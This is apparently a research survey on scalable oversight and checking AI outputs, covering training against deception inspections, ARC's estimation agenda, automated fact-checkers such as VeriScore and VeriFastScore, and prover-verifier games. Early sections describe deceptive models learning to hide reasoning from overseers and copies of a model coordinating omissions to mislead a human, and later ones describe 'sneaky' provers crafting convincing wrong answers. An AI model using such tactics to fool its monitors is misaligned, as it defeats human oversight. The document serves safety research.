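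The more serious danger is that the model learns to pass without becoming safe. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs would produce a deceptive model, and an inspection detects nine of the ten. If the developer holds the inspection back until the end, one deceptive model gets through. If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing it, all 100 may pass, either because the penalty made the nine honest or because it taught them to hide their reasoning from this particular overseer. One deceptive model remains in the first case and ten in the second, but the pass rate is the same.

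The two methods differ partly in degree. A developer who keeps changing the training until some model passes inspection is also selecting for models that pass, only more slowly. It would make sense to train against one check and keep a different one in reserve, but the reserve check is useful only if it can detect what the first one misses.

Hubinger also considers rewarding M for answers that Amp(M) approves of, instead of training it to imitate Amp(M)'s answers. Approval may teach a model more efficiently, since people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. It could also produce a better overseer, because M would learn to give the human more helpful information. But approval directly rewards M for fooling the human, and might encourage M to hide facts or make its internals harder to read.

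### Simple pieces that act together

Splitting an inspection into simple parts is meant to make each part easier to trust. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, explains why this isn't enough in a personal account of ARC's research plans. Deception, like any other kind of thinking, depends on how parts interact. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who examined a network one neuron at a time would find no deception. The parts must therefore be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate.

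The objection applies equally to an overseer made from copies of a model. In the bus lane example, suppose five copies of M₁ each answer one of the five subquestions without seeing the others' work. If M₁ were deceptive, the copy that checked the calendar could leave out the school holidays, and the copy that looked at other routes could leave out the 10% fall. The human who combined the answers would see nothing wrong. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because they have the same weights and could arrive at the same strategy separately. Christiano warns that a large team of people may similarly behave badly in unusual cases, even if each member sees only questions they can handle safely.

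Factored cognition might still make it harder for a dishonest model to mislead its overseer. Sandoval and Rushing's *Factor(T,U)* proposes using it to monitor models that may be untrustworthy more effectively.

ARC's remedy is to look for parts that are independent of one another as well as simple. Its researcher illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who samples 1,000 numbers and finds 520 that score +1 would estimate 40/1,000, or 0.04. This assumes that the other numbers resemble the sample. ARC's alternative starts from an estimate of zero and treats the scores as unrelated. The sample then doesn't change the estimate for the other numbers, so the estimated average rises only to about 40 in a billion.

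By the same principle, a neural network's good behaviour on tested inputs is no evidence about its behaviour on untested ones, which has to be estimated from the network's structure. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without seeing it cause one, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This is close to relaxed adversarial training and carries the same risk, so the estimate would have to stay accurate even as the model is trained to lower it.

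The group also wants to monitor training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were that obscure, inspecting them after each round of training would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still understand it.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. Trained networks are much harder because their weights are far from random. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, argues that explaining a whole model requires a way to decide how much effort each part of its behaviour deserves, and that nobody knows how to do this. ARC's side later replied that its plan has become much more concrete and no longer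 seems to need this step. This is hard to judge because, as ARC's researcher acknowledges, the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

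## Checking factual text claim by claim, and distilling the checker

Checking the facts in a text is easier than inspecting a model for hidden motives, because most facts leave evidence outside the model. Since 2023, researchers have built many automatic fact-checkers that split an answer into claims and judge each claim against a document or search results. These checkers can take far longer than the model took to write the answer. Some researchers have therefore distilled the whole checker into a single network, while others have kept its separate steps but made it search less often.

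Fact-checkers of this kind usually check every answer they receive, though some select which claims within an answer to check with a search. Most work on finished text, either to score a model or to correct a draft, and they produce a list of claims with a verdict on each.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Suppose a model writes three sentences about Magna Carta, the English charter of liberties:

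> King John granted Magna Carta at Windsor Castle on 15 June 1215. The pope annulled it two years later. It is the most inspiring document in English history.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, describe the three stages that most such checkers share.

1. Extraction. A language model rewrites the answer as short claims that make sense on their own. "It" becomes "Magna Carta", and "two years later" becomes "in 1217".
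2. Retrieval. The checker looks for evidence about each claim, in a fixed collection of documents or with a search engine.
3. Judgement. A model compares each claim with the evidence for it and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| King John granted Magna Carta | Histories name King John | Supported |
| King John granted it on 15 June 1215 | The charter bears this date | Supported |
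| King John granted it at Windsor Castle | The charter names Runnymede, a meadow near Windsor | Unsupported |
| The pope annulled it in 1217 | Innocent III annulled it in August 1215 | Unsupported |

FActScore, an early checker from 2023, reports the share of claims that a reliable source supports, which here is 50%. According to a comparison in *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE (2024) instead runs web searches for each claim. Both checkers try to verify everything in the answer. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced a checker that skips opinions, advice and other statements that nobody could verify, so it would ignore the sentence about the most inspiring document.

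VeriScore also lowers the score of an answer that makes few claims. If P is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and R is the number of claims divided by the model's usual number (up to a maximum of 1), the score is

2PR / (P + R)

If the model usually makes ten claims, R is 0.4 for the Magna Carta answer and the score is 0.44. A model therefore can't get a high score by making only one safe claim.

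### Factored Verification in 2023

George and Stuhlmüller's *Factored Verification* (2023) brought this approach to fact-checking from the research on factored cognition. It came from the team behind Elicit, a research assistant that began at Ought. The method checks a summary against its source, so it needs no search. One call to a model lists the summary's claims, and a separate call for each claim estimates the probability that the source supports it. The probability that the whole summary is correct is then

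p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This treats the claims as independent, and small doubts about many claims add up in a long summary. The method therefore flags a summary only when its score crosses a threshold, which George and Stuhlmüller set using a separate sample.

HaluEval, the benchmark used to test the method, pairs each document with an accurate summary and one that contains a subtle invention. With GPT-4, the method was right 76.2% of the time, hardly better than the 75.5% that GPT-4 reached by reasoning step by step about the whole summary. The weaker ChatGPT model of the time improved much more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. When a single prompt asked ChatGPT to list and verify the claims, it reached only 63.3%, so most of its gain came from making separate calls rather than from listing the claims.

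George and Stuhlmüller also had models summarise eight research abstracts at a time. They reviewed about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on claims in the summaries and agreed with all the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. After adjusting for these false alarms, they estimated that GPT-4's summaries contained an average of 0.84 hallucinations, or claims the abstracts didn't support. Showing GPT-4 a critique of each failed claim and asking for a revision reduced this to 0.46. When GPT-4 had to find the unsupported claims by reviewing its whole summary, the revised version had more detected hallucinations than the original.

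These models are several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment with ChatGPT is still relevant to distillation because a distilled checker also does both jobs in one call.

### One network instead of sixty calls

An average response in Rajendhran and colleagues' data has 14 sentences and contains 23 claims that VeriScore can verify. To check it, VeriScore makes:

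- 14 model calls to extract claims, one for each sentence
- 23 web searches, one for each claim
- 23 model calls to judge the claims

This adds up to 60 calls and takes about 100 seconds. SAFE can need more, up to 13 calls for a single claim.

Rajendhran and colleagues distilled VeriScore into VeriFastScore, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran VeriScore on thousands of responses and trained the model to reproduce its lists of claims and verdicts. The search takes place before any claims have been extracted, so VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the response as a query. It takes the roughly 186 snippets of text this returns, together with the response, and outputs every claim and verdict in a single call. Ordinary prompting did badly at this task. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, found no claims in 29% of the responses.

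The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup overall and 9.9-fold without the searches. However, its average times fall from 104 seconds to 23, a speedup of only about 4.5-fold. Perhaps the 6.6-fold figure is an average of the speedups on individual responses.

VeriFastScore's overall scores for responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The match was looser for individual claims:

| VeriScore's claim in VeriFastScore's list | Share of claims | Out of 23 claims |
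|---|---|---|
| Present with the same label | 66% | 15 |
| Present with a different label | 17.6% | 4 |
| Missing | 15% | 3 or 4 |

When both checkers found a claim, they disagreed about it roughly one time in five. Their overall scores agree better because some errors cancel out. If a checker wrongly accepts one claim and wrongly rejects another, the share of supported claims stays the same. Averaging over many responses improves agreement further, and the two checkers' scores for 12 language models, on 100 prompts each, had a correlation of 0.94. VeriFastScore is much better suited to ranking models than to judging individual claims.

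VeriFastScore is sometimes right when it disagrees with VeriScore. One response mentioned that unpredictable weather in a rainforest could bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and found no support for it. VeriFastScore extracted the right claim and accepted it.

### What the claim list still shows

VeriFastScore's output looks much like VeriScore's. It lists each claim with a verdict, so a reader can check any verdict that seems wrong, which a single score wouldn't allow. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version that produced only the score, but it was less accurate and less reliable.

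The list no longer shows how the checker reached each verdict. VeriScore judges each claim in a separate call, using the search results for that claim, so someone who doubts its verdict on Windsor Castle can read those results. VeriFastScore gives no reasons and doesn't indicate which of the 186 snippets it relied on. It also writes its claims and verdicts one after another, so its verdict on the pope could depend on what it has just written about Windsor, and a reader couldn't tell whether it did.

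Missing claims are even harder to notice. In a manual review of 401 claims from 21 responses, VeriFastScore never listed a claim that the response hadn't made, but it left out claims in 29% of the responses. If it missed the claim about Windsor, the reader would see three verdicts and no sign that a fourth was missing. VeriScore can miss claims too, but it processes each sentence in a separate call, so its record shows which sentences produced no claims.

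A developer could check the distilled checker like any other fast model. It could run on every answer, while the full pipeline runs on a random sample and on answers where a mistake would be serious. Comparing the two would show where the distilled checker's verdicts differ from the pipeline's, but it might miss errors that VeriFastScore learned from VeriScore.

Checks used as a reward during training have to be faster still, and Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore poorly suited to this use. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward system with a small model that extracts claims and another that judges them from its own knowledge. This avoids searching during training, but the verdicts come without evidence that a reader could look up.

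### Searching only when the checker is unsure

Searching takes up more than half of VeriFastScore's 23 seconds, so a faster model could save less than half of that time. A checker can also save time by searching only for claims it can't settle otherwise. The checker in *FIRE* (2024) chooses at each step between giving a verdict and running another search. This cut the cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by a factor of 16.5, with similar accuracy. Extra searches may not improve accuracy much. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), forcing FIRE to search more raised its costs without making it more accurate, and a separate study of search agents found that accuracy levelled off after about three searches.

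*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) uses two fixed thresholds, much like the escalation rule described earlier. The system starts with a scientific claim and one document, such as a paper's abstract.

1. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words.
2. The system finds the passage of the document closest in meaning to each fact.
3. A small judge model, MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact.
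4. A fact that scores 0.80 or more counts as supported, and one that scores 0.25 or less counts as refuted. Only the facts in between trigger a web search, limited to sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and the judge then scores them again.
5. Another language model reads the original claim and the verdicts on its facts and gives an overall verdict.

On 300 biomedical claims, Vinod's system scored 66.7% on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. MiniCheck alone scored 60.7%. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search scored 65.8%, too close to the system's score for the difference to mean much with 300 claims. The system's score fell to 62.0% without the web searches, to 60.3% without the splitting, and to 52.1% when a majority vote over the facts replaced the final model.

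Vinod reports that only a minority of facts triggered a search but doesn't give the share, so we can't tell how much the thresholds saved. The lower threshold is also questionable. A fact may score below 0.25 because the document contradicts it or because it doesn't mention it. A search could help in the second case, but the system won't run one.

*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim, without splitting the claim into parts. The system reads the abstract first and fetches the full paper only if the abstract doesn't settle the matter, which happened for 33% of claims. It reached an F1 score of 86.7%, 4.5 points better than the best method that read only abstracts. The test set had 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four of them.

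The results also show why a cautious model can make a good first stage. Working from abstracts alone, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the evidence did support. That would be a serious fault in a final judge, but in a first stage it only means that more claims are checked against the full paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the more dangerous error of accepting 34% of the claims that the abstract couldn't settle. A two-stage system would never check those claims against the full paper.

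A developer can also let a small model accept claims but not reject them. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model accepts a claim only if it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it. Every other claim goes to a larger language model, including those the small model labels false. This limits the false alarms that a weak small model can cause.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to manage the whole process. EAVer extracts the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident in every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group and writes a short note on the results, which it can reuse for later claims. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version on 1,447 worked examples from Claude Opus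 4.8, which had access to the correct labels.

They compared several checkers on a set of hand-labelled answers that Wan and Tan (2025) released in *FaStFact*, along with a faster checker of their own. The search counts in this table are averages over that set and one other.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
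| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% |

More searching didn't improve the catch rate. A version of EAVer that didn't use its own confidence ratings searched almost twice as often and was slightly less accurate. Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, so an answer with a single false claim would often get through. A checker has more chances to notice a problem when an answer contains several false claims.

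EAVer's confidence also didn't consistently match its accuracy. On the other set of answers, it correctly judged 85% of the claims it rated high confidence, 67% of those it rated medium and 80% of those it rated low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often sound familiar and lead to vague searches. A search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, for example, finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Low-confidence claims tend to contain unusual names, which are easier to search for.

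### Whether splitting helps

All of these checkers except Sadeghi and colleagues' split text into small claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) points out that some studies found this made verdicts more accurate, while others found it made them less accurate. Splitting can make each judgement simpler, but it adds another step that can go wrong. A claim may lose context it needs, or the splitter may change its meaning. The checker may also have to judge many trivial fragments, and one wrong verdict among them can spoil the overall result.

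*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the type of judge that Vinod later used, tested splitting claims on several datasets. Most claims broke into two to four facts, and a claim passed only if the document supported every one. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller judges, and raised costs two- to fourfold. The paper recommends against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

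In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. People then marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim. When the model was given each small claim with its own evidence, splitting raised its F1 score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was given the full evidence for the rumour, repeated after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse. Wrong verdicts on the small claims also harmed the results more than verdicts of insufficient evidence did.

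This may explain why Vinod found a benefit and the MiniCheck paper didn't, even though both used similar judges. Vinod's system matches each fact with its own passage, and its final model also rereads the original claim. The MiniCheck test compared every fact with the same document and required all of them to pass. But Vinod and the MiniCheck paper also used different data, and the people in Akhter and colleagues' study chose evidence more carefully than a search engine would.

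A deeper problem is that nobody has shown in general when splitting preserves truth. Ideally, a text would be true exactly when all the claims extracted from it are true. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found no criterion that guarantees this. In the bus lane report, for example, "The new lane cut journey times by 12%" might become "the city opened a new lane" and "journey times fell by 12%". Both are true, but the data don't show that the lane caused the fall, and the split removed that claim.

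Even when splitting a text into claims preserves their truth, it may lose what the text implies. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of misleading stories made by rearranging true statements. For instance, a company might win a contract before its director meets a minister. Telling the events in the opposite order suggests a favour that never happened, but a checker that looks at each statement separately would find nothing wrong. The stories also fooled models that read the whole text, so avoiding splitting isn't enough.

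### Training a better splitter

Some of the damage comes from poor splitting, which developers can reduce. *VetScore* (2026), a study of fact-checking for veterinary advice, manually reviewed 120 splits and found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no omissions. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one specialised subject.

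The best size for a claim depends partly on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that some judges do worse on the smallest possible facts than on slightly larger claims. It proposes training a small model to decide when to split a claim further.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained the splitter itself. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples generated by a 405-billion-parameter model. They then trained it further with a reward that depended on whether the judge reached the right verdict and whether the claims met a list of quality standards. Before it splits a sentence, the model identifies relationships such as cause, timing and negation so it can keep them in the claims. This would help with the sentence about the bus lane.

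With the same judge, the trained splitter led to an average F1 score of 71.8% across six tests, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% for FActScore's. FActScore's approach produced an average of 23 claims per text, some as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", while the trained splitter produced eight. Splitting too little also caused problems. The method that decides when to split further produced fewer than two claims per text, and when it was used on one set of long chatbot answers, the judge recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search based on a long passage is less likely to find evidence against one detail in it.

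The splitter's reward has to depend on more than whether the judge reaches the correct verdict. In one experiment, Magomere and colleagues rewarded an untrained splitter only for correct formatting and correct verdicts. It began to produce fewer, broader claims, and its F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset fell from 68.6% to 58.9%. The splitter had adapted to one judge and one kind of text.

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that breaking questions into smaller ones is easier to distil than answering them. They used GPT-3.5 for both steps, and trained Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, to replace it in one of them. They tested each combination on GSM8K's maths problems and DROP's questions about short passages.

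| Model that splits | Model that solves | GSM8K score | DROP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The ability to split problems also carried over to new tasks. A splitter trained only on DROP still helped GPT-3.5 reach 63.2 on GSM8K, while a solver trained on DROP scored 11.3 there. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving requires a lot of knowledge, which is hard to fit into a small model, whereas splitting depends on more general habits. The savings were modest because the large model still did all the solving. Wu and colleagues estimate that the total cost fell by about 17% on GSM8K and 40% on DROP.

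These experiments used older models and didn't involve fact-checking. A judge also needs less stored knowledge when it is given the evidence, so a small judge may do better than the small solvers did. Even so, the results favour distilling only the splitter rather than the whole checker. In VeriScore, a small splitter could take over the 14 extraction calls, while each of the 23 claims would still get a separate search and verdict.

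## Translating a finished answer into a form that can be checked

A fact-checker can look up where King John granted Magna Carta, but the evidence for the answer to a maths problem is the argument that leads to it. A model's argument may be too long or too muddled for anyone to follow. Developers have tried three ways to get one that people or weaker models can check:

- have the model split up the question while it answers
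- train the model to write solutions that are easy to check
- let the model answer as it likes, and have a second model rewrite the result

Splitting the question and training for clarity both change how the model answers, and in the main experiments they reduced its accuracy. Rewriting a finished answer leaves the fast model unchanged, so it fits the hybrid design best.

### Splitting the question while answering it

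*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested factored cognition on an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The model worked in three stages.

1. It listed subquestions, some of which could depend on the answers to others.
2. It answered each subquestion in a separate context, meaning a fresh call that didn't include the original question. It then updated the list and repeated the process until it had what it needed.
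3. It answered the original question using the subquestions and their answers.

For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generated questions about when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought, and with a version where the model wrote all the subquestions and answers in a single call. They also tested whether the final answer depended on the written reasoning. In separate tests, they cut the reasoning short, planted a mistake in it, and suggested a wrong answer in the user's message. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy in that test came from an influence that was missing from the reasoning.

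| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls made the answer depend much more on the written reasoning, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Both effects probably come from isolating the calls. A call that contains only the question of when Paramore formed leaves out the user's suggestion, but it also leaves out context that the model may need, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. Writing subquestions in a single call didn't protect the model from the suggestion at all.

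These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from one 2023 model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Luo, Nahian and colleagues tried their own version of the method on three recent open models. They measured the correlation between the influence of each detail in a question and how often the model's explanation cited it. Splitting the question raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83, 0.73 to 0.78 and 0.62 to 0.72, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the model they examined most closely, splitting didn't reduce the number of hidden influences.

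Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the full question when it chooses the subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect that choice. Their method deletes any detail that the explanation doesn't list as an influence, then asks the model the question again. This changes the answer to fit the explanation rather than making the explanation more honest. Combining this method with splitting the question into subquestions gave the highest correlations on two of the three models.

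### Training the answering model to be legible

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to answer grade-school maths problems correctly. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

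To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game. The prover, a large model, writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller one, scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Depending on its instructions, the prover plays either a helpful role, in which it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it earns one for incorrect solutions that do so.

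In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the verifier in both roles. Its new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is unlikely to work again. Otherwise, both models start each round afresh.

The game is meant to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution a prover of that kind could write. Real networks can only approximate both.

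The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, but its arithmetic was correct and it got 75 for the father's age.

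Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are clear to a small model are also clear to people by giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the prover had become much more accurate.

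The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People found them harder to judge in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main verifier, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case.

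*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The prover is less accurate because it has to write for a weaker reader, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They also suspect that their experiment exaggerates the tax, because the prover had to use the same text for its working and its final argument. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn that reasoning into a legible justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's chain of thought, since such pressure might teach the model to hide its intentions.

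### Leaving the solver alone and training a translator

Kim and Lee put this suggestion into practice with what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it fixed. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's text and writes a new solution. It too has two roles:

- The faithful translator has to keep the solver's final answer.
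- The sneaky translator also sees the correct answer, and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

The verifier reads the problem and the translation and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It learns from examples of correct and incorrect answers.

The translator's reward in the theoretical version is a function r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the translator has done its job and 0 if it hasn't. The function must satisfy two conditions:

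r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

So doing the job always earns more than not doing it, and a more convincing translation earns more than a less convincing one.

Kim and Lee's theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, three things are true:

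1. The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
2. The verifier gives a score of 1 to every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
3. The verifier gives a score of 0 to every solution whose answer is wrong.

Conversely, any translator and verifier that meet these conditions form part of an equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that a perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier at equilibrium can't make any on the translations it receives. If some wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky translator would do better by switching to it. A faithful translator that had changed the solver's answer would do better by restoring it.

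Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee drop this requirement, so their theorem also covers a solver that makes mistakes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and it counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right, regardless of the steps. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet the theorem's conditions without reading the argument, so the pressure to write a clear argument has to come from the verifier's limited ability.

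The rewards in the experiment are slightly different. The translator writes four versions, and any version that fails its role or doesn't beat the average verifier score loses 2 points. The others earn a reward based on how far they beat the average. If the faithful translator is defending a wrong answer, this reward becomes a penalty, but it is always smaller than 2 points, so the translator then does best by being only slightly more convincing than average.

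Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

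Translation therefore lost about one correct answer in 1,024. This is less impressive than it looks, because the faithful translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time.

The 22.3% figure probably makes the alternative look worse than it is. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier game, which used different models and training methods. They stopped it at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their single model also could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge may have caused much of the loss. A fairer comparison would let it reason as much as the solver can.

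They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge, and report only that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured. The experiment therefore shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not that it improves legibility.

### When the solver is wrong

One of Kim and Lee's sample problems concerns a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. It asks how many books people borrowed in total. The answer is 168, but the solver said 126 before it was trained. A faithful translation of that answer might have three steps:

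| Step | Is it right? |
|---|---|
| People borrowed 42 books yesterday | Yes, the problem gives this number |
| They borrowed 3 × 42 = 126 books today | Yes |
| So they borrowed 126 books in total | No, this leaves out yesterday's 42 |

If the solver's answer is wrong, a sound verifier should reject even a clear translation of it. The translation is still successful if it preserves the answer and makes the mistake easy to find.

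The translator should leave the solver's total unchanged, even though it is wrong. If the translator corrected it to 168, the verifier would be checking the translator's answer instead of the solver's, and a translator that is free to change answers can also make correct ones wrong. After a rejection, the system can have the solver try again or send the problem to a person.

With Kim and Lee's trained solver, an ideal verifier would accept the 57% of answers that are correct and reject the rest. Translation wouldn't make any more answers correct, but users would know which ones to trust.

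The samples from the trained models fall well short of this. The trained solver correctly answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator listed the 42 books and the 126 books and gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition, a step it had included before training. The sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and gave 126. Apart from the wording, the two solutions differ only in the final number, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which is right.

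This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter solution may be harder to check. A small verifier might learn to fill in a familiar missing step, while a strict step-by-step checker would reject the solution even though it is correct.

### Judging the translation step by step

The verifiers in these games give one score to a whole solution. Other systems translate an answer into separate steps so that a decomposed checker can judge each one.

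Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges decide whether each justification supports the whole change. In the library example, none of these three kinds of justification would support going from 126 books today to 126 books in total.

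Theoria checked a solver's answers to 185 expert-level questions. The solver, which could search the web, got 83.8% right. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right, but it declined to certify 58 of the solver's 155 correct answers. Judging step by step didn't make Theoria better at picking out correct answers. Two models that scored each answer as a whole did just as well, and their 105 highest-scoring answers were right 92.4% and 93.3% of the time.

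Checking a proof step by step helped most with hidden assumptions. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs, and Theoria's judges caught 90 of them, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole proof. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which Theoria's judges caught 29 out of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. A hidden assumption is easier to notice when every change needs a justification than when it is buried in flowing prose.

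This kind of check can miss a misread problem. If the first state says "at least" where the problem says "at most", every later step may still be valid. The translator could also make the solver's mistake look reasonable. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having one model list the problem's facts and requirements before it is given the solution. In the library example, the list would include a total for both days. A second model call then translates the solution into steps. A program checks the calculations, and a model judges the steps that a program can't check.

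This separation solved one more of 30 competition maths problems than translating in a single call. It also raised success on a set of robot planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%, but accuracy on puzzles about family relationships fell slightly.

VeryTrace also sends the errors it finds back to the solver, for up to five rounds. With one reasoning model acting as both solver and checker, this feedback raised the score on the competition problems from 25 to 27 out of 30, and success on 300 planning tasks from 60% to 89%. A simpler method, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, solved 26 of the competition problems and 70% of the planning tasks. Checking can improve accuracy if the solver gets another try, though each try takes more computation.

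### What a translation can justify

Like other checks of finished outputs, a translation gives a reader an argument for the answer without showing how the solver reached it. The translator receives only the solver's text. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver had guessed 168 or remembered it from training data, the translation could look the same.

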